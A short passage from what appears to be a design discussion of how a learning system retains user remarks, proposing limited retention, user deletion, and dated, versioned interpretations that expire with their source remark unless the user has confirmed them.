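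Keeping every remark forever would avoid this, but it would create a large private record that users may not want. A reasonable compromise is to keep remarks for a limited period, let users delete them, and store each interpretation with its date, its probability, the learner version that made it and a link to the original remark. When a remark expires, any interpretation based only on that remark should expire too, unless the user has confirmed it.
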